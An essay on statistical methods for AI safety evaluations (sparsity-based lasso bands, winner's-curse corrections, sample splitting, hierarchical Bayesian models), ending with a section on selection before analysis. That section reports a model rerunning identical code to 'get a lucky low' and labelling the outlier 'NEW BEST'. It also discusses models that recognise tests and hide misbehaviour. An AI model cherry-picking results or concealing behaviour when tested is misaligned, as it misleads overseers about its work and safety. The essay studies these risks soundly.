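Bach and colleagues used pay data from 70,473 American workers to estimate 62 coefficients describing how the gap between women's and men's wages varies with occupation, education and other characteristics. Without a correction, 21 coefficients were significant at the 5% level, while the simultaneous band excluded zero for 10.

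## Whether the sparsity assumption holds

The double-selection band for regression coefficients depends on approximate sparsity, the assumption that a few features capture nearly all of each relationship. With 100 prompts and 1,000 features, even a handful of relevant features is too many. With a few thousand prompts, an evaluator can often use ordinary regression, which doesn't require sparsity.

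### How few features the band allows

Orthogonality leaves only the product of the two lassos' errors as bias, and this product must shrink faster than the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. If s features matter in each regression, the usual condition is therefore:

s log p/√n → 0.

Up to an unknown constant, the left side is the possible bias in standard errors. The table evaluates it for p = 1,000.

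| Relevant features (s) | 100 prompts | 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 119,000 |
| 30 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 million |

The other coefficients need not be exactly zero. When p and n are of similar size, the usual requirement is that the best s features leave an average squared error of order s/n (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023, *The Fragility of Sparsity*). With 2,000 prompts, noise variance 1 and s = 5, that is about 0.0025.

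Prediction requires a much weaker sparsity condition than valid intervals do. A lasso predicts consistently if s log p/n tends to zero, and with 30 relevant features and 2,000 prompts this quantity is only 0.10. A lasso can therefore predict harmful responses well on new prompts even when the intervals built from it fail, so good predictions are not evidence that the band is valid.

### Controls that both lassos miss

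Double selection fails when a control matters for both the outcome and the target but both lassos drop it. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) simulated this in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, using five relevant controls, each with a coefficient of 1 in both regressions. The target's true effect was zero and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They varied only the spread of the controls, which is equivalent to varying their coefficients. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the design, given which controls the lassos kept.

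| Prompts, controls | Standard deviation of each relevant control | Relevant controls kept | Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 200 | 0.05 | None | 0.3 | 94% |
| 500, 200 | 0.15 | None | 2.3 | 38% |
| 500, 200 | 0.5 | All five | 0 | 95% |
| 10,000, 4,000 | 0.05 | None | 1.2 | 77% |
| 10,000, 4,000 | 0.15 | All five | 0 | 95% |

The failures occur when controls have intermediate strength, because omitting very weak controls does little harm and the lassos find strong ones. In both of the larger designs s log p/√n is 0.41, yet coverage is 77% in one and 95% in the other. An evaluator therefore cannot use the sparsity condition to determine whether a particular interval is sound.

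Prompt features are prone to this problem because many are rare. A binary feature present in a share q of prompts has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.15 when q is 2.3%. Sparse autoencoder features are zero for nearly all texts, so many of them vary this little or less.

Wüthrich and Zhu also tested the penalty that Belloni and colleagues recommend. With 1,000 uncorrelated features and 2,000 prompts, this penalty keeps a feature only if its estimate is more than about 4.8 standard errors from zero. If a feature's true relationships with the outcome and the target are each three standard errors, the two lassos will both drop it about 93% of the time. Five such features with effects in the same direction would shift the target's estimate by nearly one standard error, and 30 would shift it by about five.

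In the simulations with this penalty and 200 controls, the bias reached about two standard deviations with 200 observations and was still about one with 1,000. Biases of that size reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 48% and 83%, respectively.

### Results that depend on coding

A lasso's estimates also depend on how the analyst codes the variables. Suppose a judge grades each prompt's severity from 1 to 10, and harmful responses become more common at level 5 and stay equally common above it. If the analyst uses one indicator for each level, with level 1 as the baseline, the indicators for levels 5 to 10 all need nonzero coefficients. If the analyst instead uses indicators for "at least level 2", "at least level 3" and so on, only the one for "at least level 5" does. Ordinary regression gives the same estimate for the target feature under both codings, but a lasso can give different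 ones.

Kolesár and colleagues used three published studies to measure how much estimates depend on the way the controls are coded. A study of abortion and crime had 576 observations and 294 controls after redundant columns were removed. Its estimate for violent crime was −0.160, with a standard error of 0.112. Choosing at random which redundant columns to drop gave estimates from −0.216 to −0.109. Changing the point at which variables were centred before squaring gave estimates from −0.239 to +0.107, so even the sign depended on this choice. In a study of post-war employment with 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls, estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a spread of more than three standard errors.

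They then tested sparsity by comparing the lasso with ordinary regression. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the original codings, and for five of the seven under every coding they tried. The tests require fewer variables than observations, so an evaluator with 1,000 features and 100 prompts cannot use them.

The band needs most coefficients to be negligible. Prompt features from a sparse autoencoder are called sparse because each is rarely active, which does not make their coefficients negligible. A relationship that needs five features from one autoencoder might also need hundreds from another of a different size. Kolesár and colleagues show that if one of 50 variables explains everything, the probability that the relationship stays sparse after a random rotation of the variables is roughly 10⁻²¹. Real changes in how features are coded are far less drastic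 than random rotations, but an evaluator still needs a reason to expect sparsity in the features used.

### Penalties, splitting and ordinary regression

A smaller penalty would keep more of the relevant controls. When Wüthrich and Zhu halved the recommended penalty, the bias became small in designs where the target's true effect was zero. It reappeared in some designs with a nonzero effect, where the lasso kept too many irrelevant controls. They found no simple rule for choosing the penalty.

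Wüthrich and Zhu instead recommend raising both lasso penalties by 50% to see whether the estimate changes. On survey data from 9,915 households, this raised the estimated effect of eligibility for a retirement plan on wealth from $6,624 to $7,475, or by about 0.4 standard errors. The check can miss the worst case, where both lassos already keep no controls, as in the fourth row of the table above. Raising the penalties then changes nothing, and the biased estimate looks stable, so an evaluator should lower the penalties as well. Wüthrich and Zhu also advise adding controls that prior knowledge suggests, whatever the lassos select.

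Splitting the sample helps when one of the two relationships is much simpler than the other. Kolesár and colleagues note that a low sparsity level in one can then offset a high level in the other, because √(s₁s₂) replaces s in the condition. With 2,000 prompts, if 30 features matter for the outcome but only one for the target feature, the condition's value falls from 4.6 to 0.85. If five matter for the target feature, it falls to 1.9. The same coding problem applies to both regressions.

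The most convincing reply is to avoid the lasso whenever prompts far outnumber features. Ordinary regression doesn't assume sparsity, and with p features and n prompts, a method that does can under standard conditions shrink the standard errors at most by a factor of √(1 − p/n). With 200 features and 2,000 prompts, ordinary regression gives intervals about 5% wider than the best sparse method. With 1,000 features they are about 41% wider, which is still reasonable given that it removes an assumption nobody has checked. The standard errors must come from a formula designed for many controls, because the usual robust ones fail when p is a large share of n. In Wüthrich and Zhu's simulations, ordinary regression with such standard errors had close to the stated coverage throughout.

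A survey by Kolesár and colleagues suggests that many researchers could make this switch. They examined 50 highly cited empirical papers that cite the sparsity-based methods, and only one had more variables than observations.

### Changing the target instead

An evaluator with too few prompts for ordinary regression can estimate submodel coefficients instead, which does not require sparsity. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways to build intervals for these coefficients: sample splitting, conditioning on the lasso's selection, and covering every submodel. The study simulated 630 scenarios with four variables and 117 more realistic scenarios with 17 variables, using 5, 10 or 50 observations per variable and repeating each scenario 900 times.

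When cross-validation chose the penalty, the conditional intervals had median coverage 2.5 percentage points below the stated 90% in the simple scenarios and less than one point below it in the realistic ones. But in 26% of the realistic runs the intervals were unstable, mostly because they excluded their own point estimate. Setting the penalty without looking at the outcomes reduced this share to under 4%. Intervals covering every submodel were wider than necessary, and sample splitting gave acceptable coverage except for variables that the lasso rarely selected.

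These results support sample splitting as the simplest choice, but they may not hold for a screen with more features than prompts, because Kammer and colleagues studied only cases with more observations than variables.

### What behaviour scores look like

Sparsity is plausible when a few specific triggers cause a behaviour. For example, a model might comply with harmful requests mainly when the prompt contains an injected instruction or a fictional frame. Sparsity is less plausible when many features are partial measures of the same few traits, because each feature then carries a little of the relevant information.

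*Factor analysis* looks for such traits by separating the variation that scores share from the variation specific to each score (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). For capabilities, the shared part is large. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

Safety scores also overlap, but less simply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes an analysis of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, and both correlated negatively with willingness to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

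Evidence from single benchmarks is mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one dimension dominated refusals in a multilingual test. The ratio between the leading eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each dimension accounts for, was 7.4. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejected a one-factor model of the HarmBench benchmark, and found that models with three and seven dimensions predicted responses almost equally well.

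The clearest counter-evidence comes from tests of AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a rank-based version of the analysis found no factor stronger than chance would produce. The main panel had just 18 models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate common trait.

The measuring process can create overlap too. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the tested model, the auditor that questions it and the judge that scores it. The tested model had the largest effect on scores, and the auditor and judge each had about half that effect. Pooling sessions from different auditors or judges could therefore make many scores rise and fall together.

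These studies suggest that safety behaviours are more likely to reflect a few broad traits than to be completely independent. But they mostly measure how scores vary across models, while the band depends on how features vary across prompts for one model or one pair of models. Two metrics can rank models similarly and still respond to different prompts. The studies therefore give a reason to doubt sparsity but don't show that it fails.

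### Why a common trait harms regressions and spares averages

Suppose 1,000 prompt features all partly reflect one trait F, such as how openly malicious the prompt is. Each feature is 0.5F plus independent noise. F and each feature have variance 1, so any two features have a correlation of 0.25. The harm score is F plus noise with variance 1. The evaluator sees the features but not F.

The best prediction of F averages all 1,000 features. Five of them recover 62.5% of its variance, 30 recover 91%, and all 1,000 recover 99.7%. With 2,000 prompts, approximate sparsity allows 30 features to leave out about 1.5 percentage points of the variance, but they leave out 8.8. About 73 features would meet the limit, so s is about 73 and s log p/√n is about 11. Collecting more prompts does not lower this ratio while p remains large, because s also grows like √n.

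Suppose the target is the coefficient of one of these features, and the lassos keep 30 of the others. The target feature then stands in for the part of F that those 30 miss. This biases the estimate by about 2.1 standard errors, so a 95% interval covers the full-model coefficient only about 43% of the time.

A band for plain averages does not have this problem. The average of each behaviour's paired differences estimates that behaviour's effect without using controls, so none can be omitted. A trait the behaviours share only correlates the errors in their averages, and the bootstrap already accounts for that correlation.

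In this example, an analyst who knows the structure can repair the regression by adding the average of all the features as a control that the lassos cannot drop. That one column recovers nearly all of F, and the bias almost disappears. Real features may reflect several traits with unequal strength, so one column might not be enough.

### A check on an existing evaluation

Wüthrich and Zhu tested double selection on real data by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing the results with the full-data estimate. In data on 30,002 children with 78 control variables, raising the penalty by 50% produced a bias comparable to the standard deviation, even in samples of 1,600.

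An evaluator could do the same with a published table of safety results. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used one that covers 82 models and the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench 2024. No model there scored above 95% for safety, so each gave at least 285 unsafe responses, enough to study. The check would run as follows:

1. Choose one model and use its safe or unsafe responses as the outcome.
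2. Compute 1,000 features of each prompt, dropping near-duplicates and any too rare to appear in most samples of 100.
3. Treat the 5,694 prompts as the whole population. An ordinary linear regression on all of them gives the true coefficients without assuming sparsity.
4. Draw 500 samples of 100 prompts and 500 of 2,000, with replacement. In each, compute the double-selection band for the linear coefficients.
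5. Record how often the band covers all the true coefficients, and the average error of each estimate in standard errors. Errors that do not average out point to omitted controls, while correctly centred intervals that miss too often point to the standard errors or the critical value.
6. Repeat with penalties 50% lower and higher, with another coding of the features, and with their average as an extra control.

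In the samples of 2,000, the evaluator should also compute a band for the unsafe-response rates of all 82 models. These rates are plain averages over the same prompts, so the results will show how a band performs when there are no controls to omit.

The evaluator can then keep the real features and simulate outcomes with nonzero coefficients on 5, 30 or all 1,000 features. That would show how many features can be relevant before the band fails, given the correlations in real prompts.

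## How intervals can be made narrower than the full band

The full band in the running example extends 0.41 points on each side because its guarantee holds for all 1,000 behaviours, however the evaluator selects among them. Truncated-normal and false-coverage-rate intervals reduce the width by changing the guarantee. An evaluator can also narrow the intervals by using a known selection rule, collecting new data, or assuming something about how large the true effects tend to be.

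### Correcting only for behaviours that could have passed

*Locally simultaneous inference*, the method of Zrnic and Fithian, uses the data to find the behaviours that could plausibly have passed the threshold and corrects only over those. The search uses up a small part, ν, of the permitted error rate α. In their experiments ν is α/10. For an evaluator who reports every behaviour with an estimate of at least T, and whose estimates all have the same standard error, the algorithm is:

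1. Compute q, the half-width of a full simultaneous band with error rate ν.
2. Keep every behaviour whose estimate is at least T − 2q.
3. Compute the half-width of a band over the kept behaviours alone, with error rate α − ν.
4. Give each reported behaviour an interval of that half-width, or of the full band's half-width at error rate α if that is smaller.

The margin of 2q makes the method valid even though the kept list depends on the data. With probability at least 1 − ν, every estimate is within q of its true effect. In that case, every reported behaviour has a true effect of at least T − q, and every behaviour with a true effect that large has an estimate of at least T − 2q. The kept list therefore includes the whole group of behaviours with true effects of at least T − q. That group does not depend on the data, so a band over it fails with probability at most α − ν. Correcting over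 the longer kept list only widens the intervals, so the total chance of an error is at most α. Because of step 4, the intervals are never wider than the full band.

Zrnic and Fithian consider a time series of 1,000 steps in which the analyst wants a band only where the series exceeds a critical threshold. Correcting only for the steps near or above the threshold gives a band about 1.5 times narrower than the full one. With independent errors, correcting for about seven steps instead of 1,000 would narrow a 95% band by the same factor.

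In the running example, the method does not narrow the intervals. With ν = 0.005, q is 4.56 standard errors, so 2q is 0.91 points. If the evaluator reports behaviours that rose by at least 0.196 points, the algorithm keeps every behaviour, because all the estimates are above 0.196 − 2q, or about −0.72.

A larger audit with a higher threshold does get narrower intervals. Suppose an audit measures 60 metrics on 2,100 scenarios, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then 2q is 0.17 points. If the evaluator reports only metrics that rose by at least 0.25 points, the critical value needs to cover only those with estimates above 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08 points. Unchanged metrics almost never have estimates that high. If five metrics remain, the critical value falls from 3.34 to 2.61 and the half-width from 0.073 to 0.057 points.

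Zrnic and Fithian also give a version for scores between 0 and 1 that does not assume normal errors. It replaces q with √[ln(2p/ν)/(2n)], which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 behaviours, the margin is 51 percentage points with 100 scenarios and 11 points with 2,100. The method can therefore drop behaviours with rates near zero when the screen uses many scenarios, but hardly ever when it uses few.

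The same idea narrows the intervals that cover every submodel of a regression. The algorithm starts from the set of features that the lasso selected and searches outwards for every other set the lasso would have selected on similar outcomes. The correction covers only the coefficients in those models, so it can be much smaller than Berk and colleagues' correction for all possible submodels.

Unlike the full band, all these versions require the evaluator to state the selection rule. They also leave each interval's centre uncorrected, the weakness that Perry and colleagues criticise.

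### Intervals for a single winner

Locally simultaneous inference also works for an evaluator who reports only the highest estimate, but the margin doubles to 4q. In the running example, the algorithm would drop a behaviour only if its estimate trailed the highest by 1.83 points.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, designed a method for this case, the *zoom correction*. It tests each possible value t of the winner's true effect:

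1. Give every rival j the true effect that is most favourable to t, which is the smaller of t and (2/3)Xⱼ + (1/3)t, where Xⱼ is the rival's estimate.
2. Allow each rival's estimate to miss its true effect by at least half the gap between that effect and t. A rival far behind will almost never miss by so much, so it uses up almost none of the error rate.
3. Find the smallest radius r that keeps the total chance of a miss at or below α when the winner and the close rivals may each miss by r.
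4. Include t in the interval if the winner's estimate is within r of it.

The method does not require choosing ν and allows any dependence between the estimates. The interval approaches the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows. If a developer scores 20 versions of a model, and three versions tie with the winner while the other 16 trail by 14 standard errors, the critical value is about 2.5, compared with 3.02 for the full band. In the running example, the interval stays as wide as the full band because the winner's lead is too small. The winner would have to lead all its rivals by about 15.5 standard errors for its critical value to fall to about 2.0.

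A simpler correction can narrow the interval for the winner, the behaviour with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, so only the lower end of the interval needs a large correction. Perry and colleagues cite two methods that adjust Bonferroni's correction in this way. A basic version is easy to prove when all the standard errors are equal. The winner's true effect is no higher than that of the truly highest behaviour, and its estimate is no lower than that behaviour's estimate. The winner's estimate can therefore be more than 1.96 standard errors below its true effect only if the same is true of the truly highest behaviour, which has probability 2.5%. At the lower end, Bonferroni's critical value of 4.06 limits the chance of a miss to another 2.5%. For a highest estimate of 0.42, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.62 instead of from 0.01 to 0.83.

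### Hybrid intervals

An interval that conditions on which candidate won corrects the centre as well as the width, but it can become extremely long when the runner-up is close. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, limit the length by combining it with a simultaneous band:

1. Build a simultaneous band with a small error rate β. They use α/10, so for a 95% interval this is a 99.5% band.
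2. Work out how the winner's estimate is distributed, given that it won and that its true effect lies inside the band. This is a normal curve cut off below at the runner-up's estimate and at both ends by the band.
3. Include every true effect under which the observed estimate is not in either tail. The level is (1 − α)/(1 − β), or 95.5%, to allow for the chance that the band is wrong.

The hybrid interval always stays inside the 99.5% band, which limits its length. In the running example, suppose the highest estimate is 0.42 and the next is 0.38. The purely conditional interval then runs from −0.51 to 0.59, and the hybrid from −0.03 to 0.60. The hybrid is about a fifth shorter than the full band's interval, but it includes zero, which the full band's interval just excludes.

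Andrews and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on charitable giving in which 50,083 people received either a standard fundraising letter or one of 36 letters that offered to match donations. The best letter raised an average of $1.52 per person.

| Interval for the best letter | Result from the experiment | Coverage in simulations | Median length in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.83 to $2.20 | 92% | $1.88 |
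| Simultaneous band | $0.40 to $2.63 | 100% | $3.08 |
| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 | 97% | $5.91 |
| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 | 97% | $2.56 |

The simulations drew 10,000 new datasets from the original data, and 31 of the 37 options ranked first at least once. The hybrid interval was 17% shorter than the band and still covered the true value more often than the intended 95%. The experiment resembles a screen for rare harms because only about 20 of the roughly 930 people who received each letter offering a matching donation gave anything. Andrews and colleagues warn that the normal approximation is especially unreliable in such data.

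The hybrid method guarantees coverage averaged over all the candidates that might win, so coverage can fall below the stated level when certain candidates win. Its large-sample proof assumes that the number of candidates stays fixed as the sample grows, so it does not apply to a screen with more behaviours than scenarios. Zrnic and Fithian add that conditional and hybrid methods handle one target at a time, so covering a whole list jointly would require a Bonferroni correction.

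*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. When they were similar, *cross-fitting* had the least bias. This method chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its effect on another. Hybrid intervals were too wide in these simulations.

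Berman and colleagues also separate choosing the best version from estimating its effect. The loss from deploying the wrong version depends only on which one the developer picks, so the developer should use all the data to choose the safest version and correct only the published estimate and interval.

### Choosing on half of the scenarios

Sample splitting selects behaviours on one part of the data and computes their intervals on the rest, so each reported behaviour gets an ordinary interval with 95% coverage conditional on selection. With an even split in the running example, about 62 behaviours pass the 1.96 rule on the first 50 scenarios. Their intervals, computed from the other 50, extend 0.28 points each way.

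An evaluator who wants all 62 intervals to be right together needs a critical value of 3.35, which gives a half-width of 0.47, wider than the full band's 0.41 over all 1,000 behaviours. Splitting the sample in half widens every interval by 41%, while shortening the list from 1,000 to 62 reduces the critical value by only 17%. An even split gives narrower simultaneous intervals than the full band only if at most 12 behaviours pass.

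Each half of a data split can serve for both selection and testing. In *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* (2025), two teams each choose outcomes on their own part of the data and test them on the other team's part. If the intervals have level 1 − α/2, the false coverage rate across both teams is at most α. In the running example, the two teams together would choose about 118 different behaviours. These would include 25 of the 50 real effects, almost as many real effects as one evaluator would select using all 100 scenarios. The intervals would extend 0.32 points each way.

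Andrews and colleagues object that splitting the data wastes information, because a choice based on half the data is worse on average and the final interval ignores the half used for the choice. They construct intervals for the same selected target that use both halves and outperform the usual split-sample intervals. Plain splitting is still more flexible, provided nobody looks at the second half before choosing.

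### New scenarios for the selected behaviours

Evaluators of language models can often run more scenarios within hours, whereas medical researchers can seldom repeat a trial for every promising result. Evaluators can therefore use all 100 original scenarios to select behaviours, then collect new data only for the 73 that pass. With 100 new scenarios, ordinary intervals extend 0.20 points either side of the estimate, and a band over all 73 behaviours extends 0.34.

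The number of prompts this saves depends on whether each behaviour has its own prompts. If it does, testing 73 behaviours with 100 new prompts each takes 7,300 prompts, compared with 100,000 in the original screen. If the evaluator instead used another 100,000 prompts on the 73 behaviours, each would get about 1,370, and the band over them would extend only 0.09 points.

A shared-scenario audit saves little, because scoring more behaviours takes almost no extra work. An evaluator who planned 200 scenarios from the start would get a full band that covers every behaviour with a half-width of 0.29, narrower than the 0.34 from running 100 scenarios twice.

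The second run must use new scenarios. Suppose the evaluator instead re-runs the original 100, and sharing them gives the errors in the two runs a correlation of 0.5. A behaviour that did not change, but passed the screen because those scenarios happened to suit one model, will tend to look different again. The ordinary interval from the second run would cover its true effect of zero only about 82% of the time. The new scenarios should also come from the same source as the old ones, since otherwise they measure a different average.

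Confirming a result on new tasks is usually cheap, but long agentic tasks are the main exception. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that one task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 a task, 100 new tasks would cost $20,000 for each model.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

To avoid collecting new data, an evaluator may try to get more out of the existing results. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates all the effects together, treating them as draws from a common distribution, the *prior*. It estimates the prior's centre and spread from the screen, then shrinks each effect's estimate as described earlier, but towards that centre instead of zero. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

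If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, an estimate b with standard error se gets an interval with

centre wb + (1 − w)m and half-width 1.96 × se × √w, where w = τ²/(τ² + se²).

A precise estimate has a w near 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the centre. When m and τ are known, the interval is always narrower than the ordinary one because w is below 1. Uncertainty about m and τ widens it somewhat.

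Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a software package called HiBayES for such models. It allows for several levels of grouping, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within subject areas. They tried it on models that are now long out of date:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model put its accuracy at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).
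- In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, HiBayES found differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests did. On one, a set of data-science coding problems, the intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%.
- Four models attempted 165 agentic tasks, with about ten attempts at each. Models tended to pass or fail every attempt at a task, so a version that gave each task its own success rate fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

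Luettgau and colleagues state that estimates from such a model need no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because the model estimates all the parameters at once. The UK AI Security Institute likewise promises, in its *HiBayES* announcement, comparisons of many models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments.

If the true effects are draws from the prior, each interval contains its effect with 95% probability given all the data. The evaluator's selection depends only on the data, so knowing which behaviours were selected doesn't change that probability. Coverage is therefore 95% for any selected list, averaged over effects drawn from the prior.

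This approach depends on the prior matching the real spread of effects. Andrews and colleagues reply that the common normal prior removes the winner's curse when true effects follow that distribution, but not in general. In simulations based on economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, shrinkage with such a prior reduced the bias in the selected estimates but did not eliminate it.

In the running example, a mismatch causes serious errors. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the true effects has m = 0.01 and τ = 0.044, so w is 0.16 and each interval extends only 0.08 points either side of its centre. These intervals cover essentially all of the 950 unchanged behaviours. But an interval covers a true effect of 0.2 only if the estimate is above 0.71, more than five standard errors too high, so the intervals miss practically all of the 50 real effects. Overall coverage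 is still 95%, because 950 of 1,000 intervals are right. Among the 73 behaviours that pass the 1.96 rule, coverage is 65%, better than the ordinary interval's 34%, but every real change looks smaller than it is.

The correct prior gives each behaviour a 5% chance of an effect of 0.2 and a 95% chance of no effect. Under this prior, an estimate of 0.25 implies a 51% chance that the behaviour changed, and that probability stays correct however the behaviour was selected. But the data barely distinguish the correct prior from the normal one. About 1.2 estimates per run are expected to exceed 0.4 under the correct prior, compared with about 0.2 under the normal prior.

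The examples in *HiBayES* do not test the claim about selection, because they involve few comparisons and the first two have hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark. With that much data, the prior hardly matters. In the first example, the prior for the spread between coding and reasoning has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The observed gap was 37 points, and the data outweighed the prior. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the same percentages on only 20 questions of each kind, this prior would have shrunk the estimated gap to about 2 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for samples of that size, though they also advise analysts to check what their priors imply before fitting the model.

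*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical modelling with simpler intervals and with bootstraps. Hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability is useful when tasks are expensive to run, but it is not evidence of coverage, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

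### Comparison

The widths below are for the running example. For asymmetric intervals, the table gives half the total length, calculated with a highest estimate of 0.42 and a runner-up of 0.38.

| Method | Guarantee | Half-width | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full band | All 1,000 intervals together | 0.41 | A count of every behaviour that could have been reported |
| Locally simultaneous | All reported intervals together | 0.41 | A stated threshold, with many estimates far below it |
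| Zoom correction | The winner's interval | 0.41 | A winner far ahead of most rivals |
| Asymmetric Bonferroni | The winner's interval | 0.30 | Equal standard errors |
| Hybrid | The winner's interval | 0.32 | Normal estimates with known correlations |
| Even split, ordinary intervals | Each reported interval, given the selection | 0.28 | Independent scenarios and an untouched second half |
| Even split, band over 62 | All reported intervals together | 0.47 | The same |
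| 100 new scenarios, ordinary intervals | Each reported interval, given the selection | 0.20 | New scenarios from the same source |
| 100 new scenarios, band over 73 | All reported intervals together | 0.34 | The same |
| Hierarchical model, normal prior | 95% on average over effects drawn from the prior | 0.08 | A prior that matches the true effects, which fails here |

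## Selection that happened before the band was computed

Every correction so far starts from a table of scores. By then, people have already chosen which behaviours to score, how to word the prompts, which run to keep and which version of the model to test. If they made any of these choices after seeing results, p should include the options they rejected. Otherwise, the band's critical value is too small.

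### Choices that p leaves out

Suppose an auditor reads the transcripts from the 100 scenarios in the running example and notices that the new model often criticises its predecessor. The auditor writes a judge instruction for this behaviour, scores the same transcripts and adds an interval to the band, which raises p from 1,000 to 1,001. The correct p is far larger, because it must count every instruction the auditor might have written after noticing a different pattern. If there were only a million possible patterns, the critical value would be 5.45 instead of 4.06, making the intervals about a third wider. But nobody can list everything an auditor might have noticed. Counting every ten-word description from a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ candidates and a critical value of about 11.8. With 100 scenarios, the normal approximation cannot be trusted that far into the tails.

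An evaluator may also rewrite the prompts until an effect appears. If the two models do not differ and every rewrite uses new scenarios, each 95% band can have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. A single band covering ten versions of 1,000 behaviours has p = 10,000 and needs a critical value of 4.56. An evaluator who has not set a maximum number of attempts can give attempt k an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to at most α however many attempts there are, and the critical value at the tenth attempt is about 5.04.

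Rewriting a prompt also changes what the evaluator measures. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same benchmark questions. Measured safety typically differed by 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Replacing the judge model with a keyword-based refusal detector would by itself have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The value of p doubles when an evaluator tries two scoring rules and keeps the more interesting result.

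Selecting among reruns is the simplest case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card describes an example in which the model did the selecting. A user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds, about two standard deviations faster, as "NEW BEST". Its reasoning included the plan "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low."

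If all 160 runs used the same code and the timings were normal, about 3.6 runs would be at least two standard deviations faster than average, and the chance of at least one would be about 97%, so chance alone explains the 1.4% improvement. An ordinary 95% interval around the record would end just short of the median. Counting all 160 runs as candidates widens the interval to 3.6 standard deviations each way, which easily includes the median. This was a speed measurement, and Anthropic presents it as an example of the model's shortcomings as a researcher. A model that ran safety tests in the same way could make a behaviour appear to have improved, and a reader who saw only the final number could not tell.

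### Checkpoints chosen because they passed

Developers save versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints* or snapshots. Anthropic states that results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. A developer might run the same tests on many snapshots, use the results to adjust training, and release a snapshot once most tests pass. The released model would then be certain to pass most of those tests, whether or not it is safe.

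Testing several snapshots and releasing the first that passes can remove most of the evidence a pass provides. Suppose a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time, an unsafe one passes 20% of the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If the developer tests only one snapshot, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. Now suppose the developer tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes, and that the training in between never makes an unsafe model safe. An unsafe model then produces a passing snapshot 89% of the time, and a safe one almost always does. A reader who knows only that the released snapshot passed should therefore put the probability of safety at 53%. If the reader also learns that nine snapshots failed first, they should conclude that the model is almost certainly unsafe.

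Counting the snapshots in p corrects for luck, but not for changes that training makes to the model. A model may learn to behave well in the tested scenarios and still misbehave in similar ones. A more capable model may recognise that it is being tested and hide how it would otherwise behave. Both would pass with scores that are accurate for the tested scenarios. No critical value can correct for this, because the scenarios have shaped the model and are no longer an independent sample of the situations it will meet.

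A developer could reply that its auditors search for inputs that cause bad behaviour instead of rerunning a fixed list, which leaves the model less to memorise. This only delays the problem, because a developer who trains until the search finds nothing has selected a model that defeats that search. The developer could also reply that some findings never guide training, so those tests can count as stronger evidence. This is a good answer if the developer identifies those tests.

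Results from earlier snapshots are also evidence. A model that was learning to conceal bad behaviour would probably have failed to hide it at some point, for instance by misbehaving only in the most realistic scenarios. Readers can use this evidence only if the developer publishes the earlier results.

Finally, a developer may decide to release a model on other grounds, such as the model's inability to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, so the alignment tests don't have to establish safety by themselves. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

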